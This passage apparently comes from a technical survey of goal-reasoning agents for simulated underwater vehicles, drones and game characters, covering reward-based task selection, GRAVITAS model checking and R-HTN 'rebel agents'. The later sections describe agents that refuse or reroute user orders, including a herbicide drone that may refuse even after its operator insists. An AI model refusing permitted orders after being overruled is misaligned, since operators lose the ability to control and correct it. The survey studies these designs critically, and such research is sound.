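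It takes 10 minutes to travel between A and B, 15 between A and the vessel, and 5 between B and the vessel. The totals include the trip back:

| Tasks | Shortest total time | Reward | Within 100 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95 minutes | 80 | yes |
| A and the vessel | 90 minutes | 75 | yes |
| B and the vessel | 65 minutes | 55 | yes |
| All three | 115 minutes | 105 | no |

The agent surveys both regions and leaves the vessel alone. If it had followed a rule to visit the vessel first, it would have had time to survey only one region.

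The order of A and B does not affect the time or the reward, but it can affect the risk. The vehicle will be in region B from minute 60 to minute 85 if it surveys A first, and from minute 10 to minute 35 if it starts with B. If the agent expects a ferry to cross B at around minute 70, and meeting it would exceed the risk budget, the agent has to start with B, and so avoids the ferry without forming a separate goal to do so.

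The result depends heavily on the rewards. If the operator had valued the inspection at 35, surveying region A and inspecting the vessel would together be worth 85, and the agent would drop region B. The formula does not account for the surveys being the mission and the inspection being an extra.

Wilson and Aha also let the agent complete a quarter, half or three quarters of some tasks. If half a survey earns half the reward, and the ferry isn't coming, the best choice changes again. The vehicle can survey three quarters of A and three quarters of B, inspect the vessel, and return after 98.75 minutes with a reward of

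$$0.75 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 30 + 25 = 85.$$

This is more than the 80 for two complete surveys. But the vehicle has left both regions unfinished, which defeats the purpose if the operator wanted ships to pass through them safely. The operator could prevent this by giving no reward for a partial survey, but would have to think of it beforehand.

### Four optimizers against two baselines

With three tasks there are only 15 possible sequences, so an agent can check them all. With ten there are almost ten million, and the orienteering problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Wilson and Aha therefore used methods that look for a good sequence in the time available. They tested four:

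- GRASP adds tasks in random order, putting each one where it costs least, until no more fit within the budgets. It then swaps in omitted tasks that would increase the reward.
- A genetic algorithm keeps the best of 20 candidate sequences and recombines and alters the rest.
- In ant colony optimization, ten simulated ants build sequences, and later ants tend to follow the links in the best ones.
- Bee colony optimization improves a set of random sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones.

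The test simulated a search for mines in a 1 km by 1 km area of Boston Harbor. Two underwater vehicles had to survey three regions and then go back to scan any objects that looked like mines. Each vehicle planned for the whole team so it could predict what the other would do. The vehicles could also wait in place, surface to send the operators a message, or collect better data on a surface vessel.

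Two surface vessels moved through the area, imitating either ferries on a straight course or pleasure craft that wandered about. Vehicles incurred risk within 150 meters of a vessel, at a rate that rose steadily from 0 points per second at that distance to 100 at zero distance. The vehicles had four hours and a risk budget of 1,000 points. At 75 meters from a vessel, a vehicle would use up that budget in 20 seconds.

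The agents reconsidered their goals every three minutes and whenever a vehicle was out of position or found a new object. They had ten seconds to choose a sequence each time. Both baselines started with a plan from GRASP. One never changed it, while the other could replan but couldn't change its goals or their order.

Wilson and Aha averaged the results over five random versions of the mission:

| Agent | Reward | Risk |
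|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | highest of all | over the budget |
| Replanning with fixed goals | lower than with the fixed plan | same problem, but less severe |
| Goal reasoning with GRASP | second lowest of all | within the budget on average, and lower than both baselines |
| Goal reasoning with the other three methods | lower than with the fixed plan | poor at avoiding risk |

No goal reasoning method did better on both reward and risk. Wilson and Aha regard GRASP's low reward as a natural consequence of avoiding the vessels, and suspect that the changing situation often made its plans obsolete before the vehicles could complete them. The experiment didn't test the second explanation, but it is plausible because the agents reconsidered their goals at least 80 times in a full four-hour mission. A vehicle that sets off for one region and then turns back for another loses time.

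The comparison is informative because GRASP also produced the baselines' plans. The fixed plan shows how much reward the vehicles could earn by ignoring the traffic, and GRASP with goal reasoning gave up some of that reward to keep them out of danger. If the operator meant the risk budget as a real limit, the fixed plan's higher reward matters little. But goal reasoning didn't guarantee staying within the limit, because the other three optimizers could also change goals and did so badly.

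The results for risk are also disappointing given how much help the agents had. They could always observe each vessel's exact position, heading and speed, and the two vehicles could communicate continuously, which is unrealistic underwater. GRASP's average risk also doesn't guarantee that the vehicles stayed within the limit on each mission. For example, risks of 500 in two missions and 1,300 in three would average 980, but the vehicles would have exceeded the limit in three of the five.

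An agent can exceed its budget even if the formula is correct, because the formula limits only the risk the agent predicts. If a pleasure craft turns toward the vehicle after the agent has chosen a route, the actual risk may be much higher. The agent can choose a new sequence at the next opportunity, but the risk it has already taken still counts against the budget.

### What the operator's numbers settle

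Rewards and budgets give the operator more control than ARTUE's intensities in some ways. The agent can't spend half the mission on a small goal just because that goal ranks slightly higher, since it weighs the time against everything else it could do. It also doesn't need a rule for returning to the survey after a detour, because the survey is already in the sequence. In both respects the design resembles hindsight optimization, but the agent still has a list of goals, so a person can read what it plans to do and in what order.

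Waiting in place is the clearest example of a subordinate goal in this design. It earns no reward, so the agent has a reason to wait only if waiting helps it complete other tasks within its budgets. In the 2018 tests, by contrast, retreating to the safe point had a higher priority than the survey, whether or not it helped the survey.

Goals with rewards of their own are harder to keep in their place. ARTUE never puts several minor goals ahead of a major one unless at least one of them has a higher intensity. The orienteering agent adds rewards together, so five inspections worth 10 points each can displace a survey worth 40. An operator could protect the main task $M$ by making its reward larger than all the others combined:

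$$r(M) > \sum_{T \neq M} r(T).$$

If $M$ fits within the budgets, the best sequence must then include it, because $M$ alone is worth more than everything else together. But an optimizer limited to ten seconds may not find the best sequence. The inequality can also fail during the run. If the main survey is worth 100 points and the other tasks 90 in total, three newly discovered objects worth 10 points each raise the others' total to 120.

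The operator also lets the agent decide which parts of the mission to give up. When the agent can't survey every region, it drops those that add least to the total reward, so an operator who cares about a particular region has to reflect that in that region's reward. This delegates a lot to the agent, but it may be unavoidable when the vehicle is out of contact.

Wilson and Aha also assume that goals can't conflict. In practice they might, for instance if the vehicle surfaces to send a message while trying to avoid detection. GRAVITAS, another agent for simulated underwater vehicles, checks its selected goals for such conflicts.

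A budget also allows small amounts of any risky behavior. With a risk budget of 1,000, a vehicle may spend ten seconds 75 meters from a vessel if the reward is high enough. If an operator never wants the vehicle to come that close, the vehicle needs a rule that no reward can outweigh.

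## Agents that check goals and tasks against explicit limits

Two later designs let people state limits that no reward can outweigh. GRAVITAS, which controls a simulated underwater vehicle, can detect conflicts between its goals by searching through their possible consequences. R-HTN, which controls simulated aircraft and game characters, tests each action against built-in rules before carrying it out. ARTUE had neither check and ranked its goals by intensity alone.

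This report covers R-HTN, although neither of its test domains is naval, because David Aha helped design both R-HTN and ARTUE and has continued the same line of research.

### Planning with a model checker

Bride, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *GRAVITAS*, describe an agent for the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle. They work mainly at Griffith University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and first introduced the design in *Towards trustworthy AI for autonomous systems* (2018). Like the NRL researchers, they designed their agent for long missions with little operator contact and wanted plans that people could trust.

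GRAVITAS plans by model checking, a method engineers normally use to find faults in hardware and software. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and exhaustively searches the states the system could reach. If it finds a bad state, it returns the steps that lead there. GRAVITAS instead searches for a good state, such as one in which the vehicle has surveyed every area and returned, and uses the steps that lead there as its plan.

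The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. The monitor turns sensor readings into estimates of the vehicle's position and speed.
2. The interpreter updates a formal model of the vehicle and its surroundings.
3. The evaluator checks whether the current plan still meets the specifications. If it does, the vehicle continues.
4. If it doesn't, a model checker called PAT (Process Analysis Toolkit) selects goals and makes a new plan.
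5. The controller turns the plan into headings, speeds and depths.

PAT selects the goals and plans for them in one search, so the agent knows the estimated cost of a goal before it commits to it. Each task or goal in the model has the form

$$e = \langle E_e, g_e, \tau_e \rangle,$$

where $E_e$ is a set of smaller tasks and goals, $g_e$ is a condition that must hold before $e$ can take effect, and $\tau_e$ is the resulting change in the state. For a trip to a new location, the condition is that the vehicle hasn't been there and has enough energy. The change updates its position and subtracts the energy it used.

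Operators can express what they want in two ways. They can give locations rewards, which PAT adds up and weighs against the energy cost, or they can put locations in a critical set $C$, which every acceptable plan must visit. If $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the total reward of plan $\pi$ minus its costs, PAT looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \Lambda(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ visits every } i \in C.$$

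The critical set protects the core of the mission more directly than a large reward does, because no number of minor goals can displace anything in it. But the operator must choose its contents carefully. In one example, returning to the recovery point earns a very large reward but is not required. If the vehicle had enough energy to visit the critical locations but not to return afterwards, every acceptable plan would leave it stranded.

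### Two goals that cannot both succeed

Suppose the vehicle has finished its survey and has to report the results. It can send them by sound to a friendly ship if one is nearby, or surface and use a satellite. The only ship nearby is hostile, and the vehicle must avoid it. The vehicle could achieve either goal alone, but surfacing to report would expose it to the hostile ship.

Bride and colleagues write the goals as two conditions on the state, that the vehicle has reported and that it has had no contact with the hostile ship. They then use PAT to check whether the vehicle can reach a state in which both hold. PAT searches all the available tasks and finds that the vehicle can't.

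With a longer list of goals, the agent also needs to find which ones conflict. Bride and colleagues give a procedure that repeatedly splits the list in half. For example, suppose the first split puts "report" and "survey another area" in one group and "avoid contact" and "return home" in the other. Each group is achievable separately, so the conflict must involve both. The procedure keeps the second group fixed and finds that "report" alone conflicts with it. It then keeps "report" fixed and narrows the second group to "avoid contact". "Report" and "avoid contact" form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that removing either goal would resolve the conflict.

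The procedure identifies the conflict but doesn't determine which goal should take priority. That depends on the rewards and requirements people have set, unless there is another way to achieve both goals. Wilson and Aha write that GRAVITAS generates "deconfliction plans" when goals conflict. The agent can combine its existing tasks in new ways but can't invent a missing one. In the reporting example, the designers had to add a task that moves the vehicle away from the hostile ship before PAT could find a plan that used it.

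### What the guarantee covers

Before a mission, designers can also use PAT to verify the planning model itself. If $p$ is the model and $c$ is a condition that should always hold, they check that

$$p \models \Box c,$$

where $\Box$ means "in every state from now on". Bride and colleagues verified that their example model produces no plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. This is much stronger than testing the planner on a few hundred missions, because it covers every plan the model allows.

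But the guarantee holds only within the model. If the vehicle hasn't detected a hostile ship, the model doesn't contain it, and a verified plan may take the vehicle right beside the ship. The guarantee also covers only the high-level plan. Other software turns that plan into movements, and Bride and colleagues have not verified that a given rudder angle will take the vehicle where the plan requires.

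A mistake in a task's conditions can also make a plan unsafe. In example code from Bride and colleagues, the condition for a trip compares the remaining energy with the distance, but the trip uses energy equal to the distance multiplied by a rate. At 2 units of energy per meter, a vehicle with 150 units left could start a 100-meter trip that needs 200. A separate check that energy never falls below zero would expose this error, which is a good reason to state limits independently of the tasks they restrict. However, no check of the model would reveal an incorrect rate.

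Exhaustive search also takes time. The researchers timed PAT on the kind of small computer that a customized REMUS-100 carries, averaging five runs for each setting:

| Survey areas | Choosing the order of the areas | Also choosing where to enter and leave each area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 3 | 0.01 seconds | 3.20 seconds |
| 4 | 0.03 seconds | 40.26 seconds |
| 5 | 0.16 seconds | 290.70 seconds |

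The vehicle travels at about 1.5 meters per second, so it would cover more than 400 meters while PAT worked out the detailed plan for five areas. For larger problems, the researchers propose using a faster, unverified planner to suggest a plan, which PAT then checks. Checking one plan is much quicker than searching through all of them. If the plan fails the check, the other planner has to find a different one. The accepted plan may not be the best one, but it has the same guarantee as a plan that PAT found itself.

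### A simulated survey in a strong current

The published test simulated one mission with three survey areas, worth 22,807, 31,313 and 51,918 points. The vehicle started with 60,000 units of energy. There was a 20% chance of a strong opposing current, which would double the vehicle's energy use for an unpredictable time.

The current appeared during the first survey, which used 23,284 units of energy instead of the expected 14,400. The agent couldn't tell why, but it raised its estimate of future energy use by 62% and planned again. Under the new estimate, it could survey only one of the two remaining areas before going home, so it chose the more valuable one. That survey took 17,411 units instead of the predicted 27,216, because the current had returned to normal by then and the vehicle could skip the last pass. The vehicle then went to the recovery point. An earlier version of the paper,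 *GRAVITAS* (2019), reports that planning took about one second each time.

Bride and colleagues emphasize that nobody had reviewed the new plan, but that the method guaranteed it would meet the mission requirements. The plan dropped a third of the survey areas, so "requirements" has a narrow meaning here. The guarantee also depended on an energy estimate that turned out to be much too pessimistic. The agent assumed that the bad conditions would last, and may have dropped an area it could have surveyed.

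This single run shows that the agent can adapt its goals to its remaining energy. The run included no hostile ship, so it did not test the check for conflicting goals, and it included no other agent for comparison. The researchers have run the software on the type of computer chip the vehicle uses, but the survey took place in simulation.

### Agents that can refuse an order

GRAVITAS applies its limits to plans that the agent makes for itself, while R-HTN also applies its limits to orders from its user. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) use the term "rebel agents" for agents that can object to or reject goals that others assign to them. They intend these agents to be cooperative, and they list safety and ethics among the reasons to refuse.

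*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) is motivated by the problem that a person controlling several drones at once can easily overlook one heading into restricted airspace. In earlier experiments with the RESCHU simulator, users often failed to reroute drones in this situation because they were busy with other tasks. An agent with a rule against entering such areas could avoid them without waiting for the user to notice.

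R-HTN extends SHOP, the forerunner of the HTN planner in ARTUE. It also builds on a maritime agent from *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting* (Yuan, Munoz-Avila and colleagues, 2022). That agent patrols a simulated minefield so that ten transport ships can cross. After each action, a function called a task modifier takes the current state and task list and returns a new list. When the agent finds a mine, for instance, the function adds a search of neighboring cells. More ships survived with this agent than with no agent or with one that added tasks at random.

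A task modifier can add, reorder or delete any task, including the one the user assigned. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the agent abandons its patrol to follow a suspicious boat. R-HTN also rewrites its task list, but only when a rule requires it.

### How R-HTN checks an action

The rules are called directives. A directive is a function $\delta : S \to \{\text{True}, \text{False}\}$ that returns True when a state violates the rule, for example because an aircraft is in a forbidden area. Before it acts, R-HTN takes the first task on its list and breaks it down until it reaches an executable action $a_0$. It then does the following:

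1. It tests every directive on the current state $s$. If $\delta(s)$ is True for any of them, it calls a repair procedure, which returns a new list of tasks.
2. If the current state violates nothing, it predicts the next state $a_0(s)$ and tests every directive on that. If $\delta(a_0(s))$ is True for any of them, it calls a second repair procedure.
3. If a repair changed the list, it starts again with the new list and does not carry out $a_0$.
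4. Otherwise it carries out $a_0$, observes the actual result and continues with the remaining tasks.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare three agents. The compliant agent ignores the directives and follows the user's orders. The nonadaptive agent stops when continuing would violate a directive and waits for a new command. The adaptive agent repairs its list of tasks and keeps trying to reach the user's goal.

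ARTUE uses its predictions to notice surprises after they happen, whereas R-HTN uses its own predictions to prevent an action. For example, if a directive prohibited flying into storms, R-HTN would refuse to fly into one it had predicted.

### A detour around a red zone

The drones in the first test domain move on a grid and must avoid "red zones", blocks of four cells that stand for hazards such as bad weather. In an example adapted from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, with illustrative coordinates, a drone is at (6, 4) and its user has sent it to (4, 9). The second number increases downward. The planner's next action is to move down, but a red zone covers (6, 5), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 6).

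The current state violates nothing, but the predicted one does. The adaptive agent therefore considers its other moves and picks the permitted one that leaves it closest to the destination, counting horizontal and vertical steps:

| Move | New position | Remaining distance | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (6, 5) | 6 | no |
| Left | (5, 4) | 6 | yes |
| Right | (7, 4) | 8 | yes |
| Up | (6, 3) | 8 | yes |

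The agent replaces "move down" with "move left" and leaves the next task, "reach the destination", on its list. From (5, 4) it can go straight down past the zone and then left. The trip takes seven moves, as many as the shortest route through the zone. The agent still does what the user asked, though the user may not have expected this route.

Looking only one move ahead can also trap the agent. Suppose the destination is (6, 9), directly below the drone. Left, right and up now all leave it six steps away, so the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. If it goes right, the zone is still below it, and the best permitted move is back to where it started. The drone could go back and forth without violating a directive until the zone moved or its energy ran out. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues propose longer lookahead as future work, mainly for domains where an agent can't retrace its steps.

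### Three agents in two games

The drone domain, O-RESCHU, has a 20-by-20 grid with ten red zones. Five drones start from the same cell, and a simulated user sends each to a different destination. Every drone has 38 energy points, enough for the longest direct trip on the map. A normal move costs 1 point, and a move into, out of or within a red zone costs 20. The researchers varied the chance that red zones would relocate at each time step from 0 to 50%, and ran 100 episodes for each setting and agent type:

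| Average per episode | Compliant | Nonadaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations reached, out of 5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2.5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| Violations of the directives | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy points used | 140 to 160 | fewest | about half the compliant agents' total |

The adaptive agents sometimes failed because a red zone covered their destination or because they ran out of energy on a detour.

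There were no violations, but the simulation makes them easy to avoid. Red zones never appear on top of a drone, and each move has exactly the predicted result, so an agent that checks one move ahead can't end up in a zone by accident. In real wind, a drone might drift into a zone after choosing a permitted move.

Saving energy is also a strong reason to follow the directive. Entering and leaving a red zone uses 40 points of energy, more than a drone's entire supply, unless the zone moves away in the meantime. The user also wants to save energy, so following the directive nearly always serves the user's interests. The adaptive agent rebels only mildly, mostly by correcting a bad route.

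The second domain, MONSTER, is a game in which a player sends a single character to collect gold on the same kind of map. Monsters replace the red zones, and the only directive is to avoid sharing a cell with a monster. The researchers describe this as giving the character a cowardly personality. The map has seven piles of five coins, so the character can collect at most 35. The player assigns one pile, then a second after the character reaches the first or gives up on it. A healthy character that meets a healthy monster has an even chance of dying.

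The compliant character died in more than half of the episodes and violated the directive about once per episode. The other two never died or violated it. The adaptive character reached the most assigned piles and collected the most gold, while the other two collected amounts similar to each other. Avoiding fights helped the player because fights were so dangerous. If the characters could win 95% of their fights, the adaptive one would still refuse every fight, and the compliant one might well bring back more gold.

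### Who has the last word

In R-HTN, directives take priority over the user's task. The adaptive agent first tries a different route and gives up the task only if it can't find a permitted way to complete it. For example, the character abandons its assigned gold if a monster is standing on it. This approach keeps the agent closer to its mission than ARTUE's intensities do, because an unexpected event can't create a competing goal. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues draw the same contrast with earlier rebel agents based on GDA, which responded to a conflict by forming a new goal.

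An earlier agent from Aha's group had more authority. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated drone that sprays herbicide on invasive plants. If the spray would also hit an endangered plant, the drone may object, explain why and suggest other targets. The operator can accept or insist. If the operator insists, a weighted random choice determines whether the drone refuses, so the operator can't be sure the order will be carried out.

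R-HTN's refusals are predictable, but its user cannot overrule a directive. The nonadaptive agent stops and returns the decision to the user, but any new command is subject to the same directives. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues suggest that future versions should explain their refusals and let the user override them. An override would help when a directive is wrong for the situation, but it would also let a distracted or malicious user send the drone into the restricted airspace.

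An agent's developers have authority over it, as well as its user. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that an agent that disobeys its user may be doing what its developers programmed it to do. She argues that human designers should keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which an agent may act against an instruction. By that standard, R-HTN obeys the people who wrote its directives even when it disobeys its user.

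### When a directive is wrong or missing

R-HTN accepts any directive it can test on a state, regardless of the directive's source or purpose. People also write the repair procedures for each domain. If nobody has written a directive about other aircraft, the agent will fly around a red zone and into the path of an airliner without detecting a problem. ARTUE had a similar gap when no principle covered a situation, but it usually continued its mission. A detour takes R-HTN somewhere its user didn't plan to send it, so a missing directive can matter more during a repair than on the original route.

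A directive can also be too strict. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues mention a drone that has to cross a red zone to avoid a crash. A directive returns only True or False, so the agent can't weigh a brief violation against the loss of the aircraft. A planner that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them could, but it would also cross the zone for a large enough reward. Designers could write the exception into the directive if they anticipated it.

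When an action would violate several directives, the agent responds to one of them arbitrarily. If the agent is already violating a directive, the algorithm doesn't test the predicted next state, so a drone trying to leave one red zone gets no warning that its next move would break a different rule. The repair procedure for that case would have to check the next state. It would also have to detect when it has already repaired the list and leave it unchanged. Otherwise the agent would keep repairing the list without moving, because it remains in violation until it acts. The experiments never tested this, since no drone began in a red zone or had one appear on top of it.

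A limit can come from the agent's existing goals instead of a separate list. In *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures*, Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux (2020) return to the drone with herbicide and give it a goal for each plant, to remove the two invasive ones and preserve the three native ones. The drone sprays the first invasive plant and unexpectedly kills a native plant beside it. It then checks its remaining goals, finds that spraying the second invasive plant would kill the other two native plants, and refuses. It achieves three of its five goals, while an agent that sprays both invasive plants achieves two.

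The drone needed no rule against harming native plants separate from its goals. But it starts checking only after it has lost one plant, and the method counts every goal equally, so the drone would spare the two native plants even if the second invasive plant were the one the operator most needed to remove. Its prediction also depends on an accurate model of how far the herbicide spreads. Mohammad and colleagues propose that the agent learn a better model when its predictions fail, but their experiments did not yet include learning.
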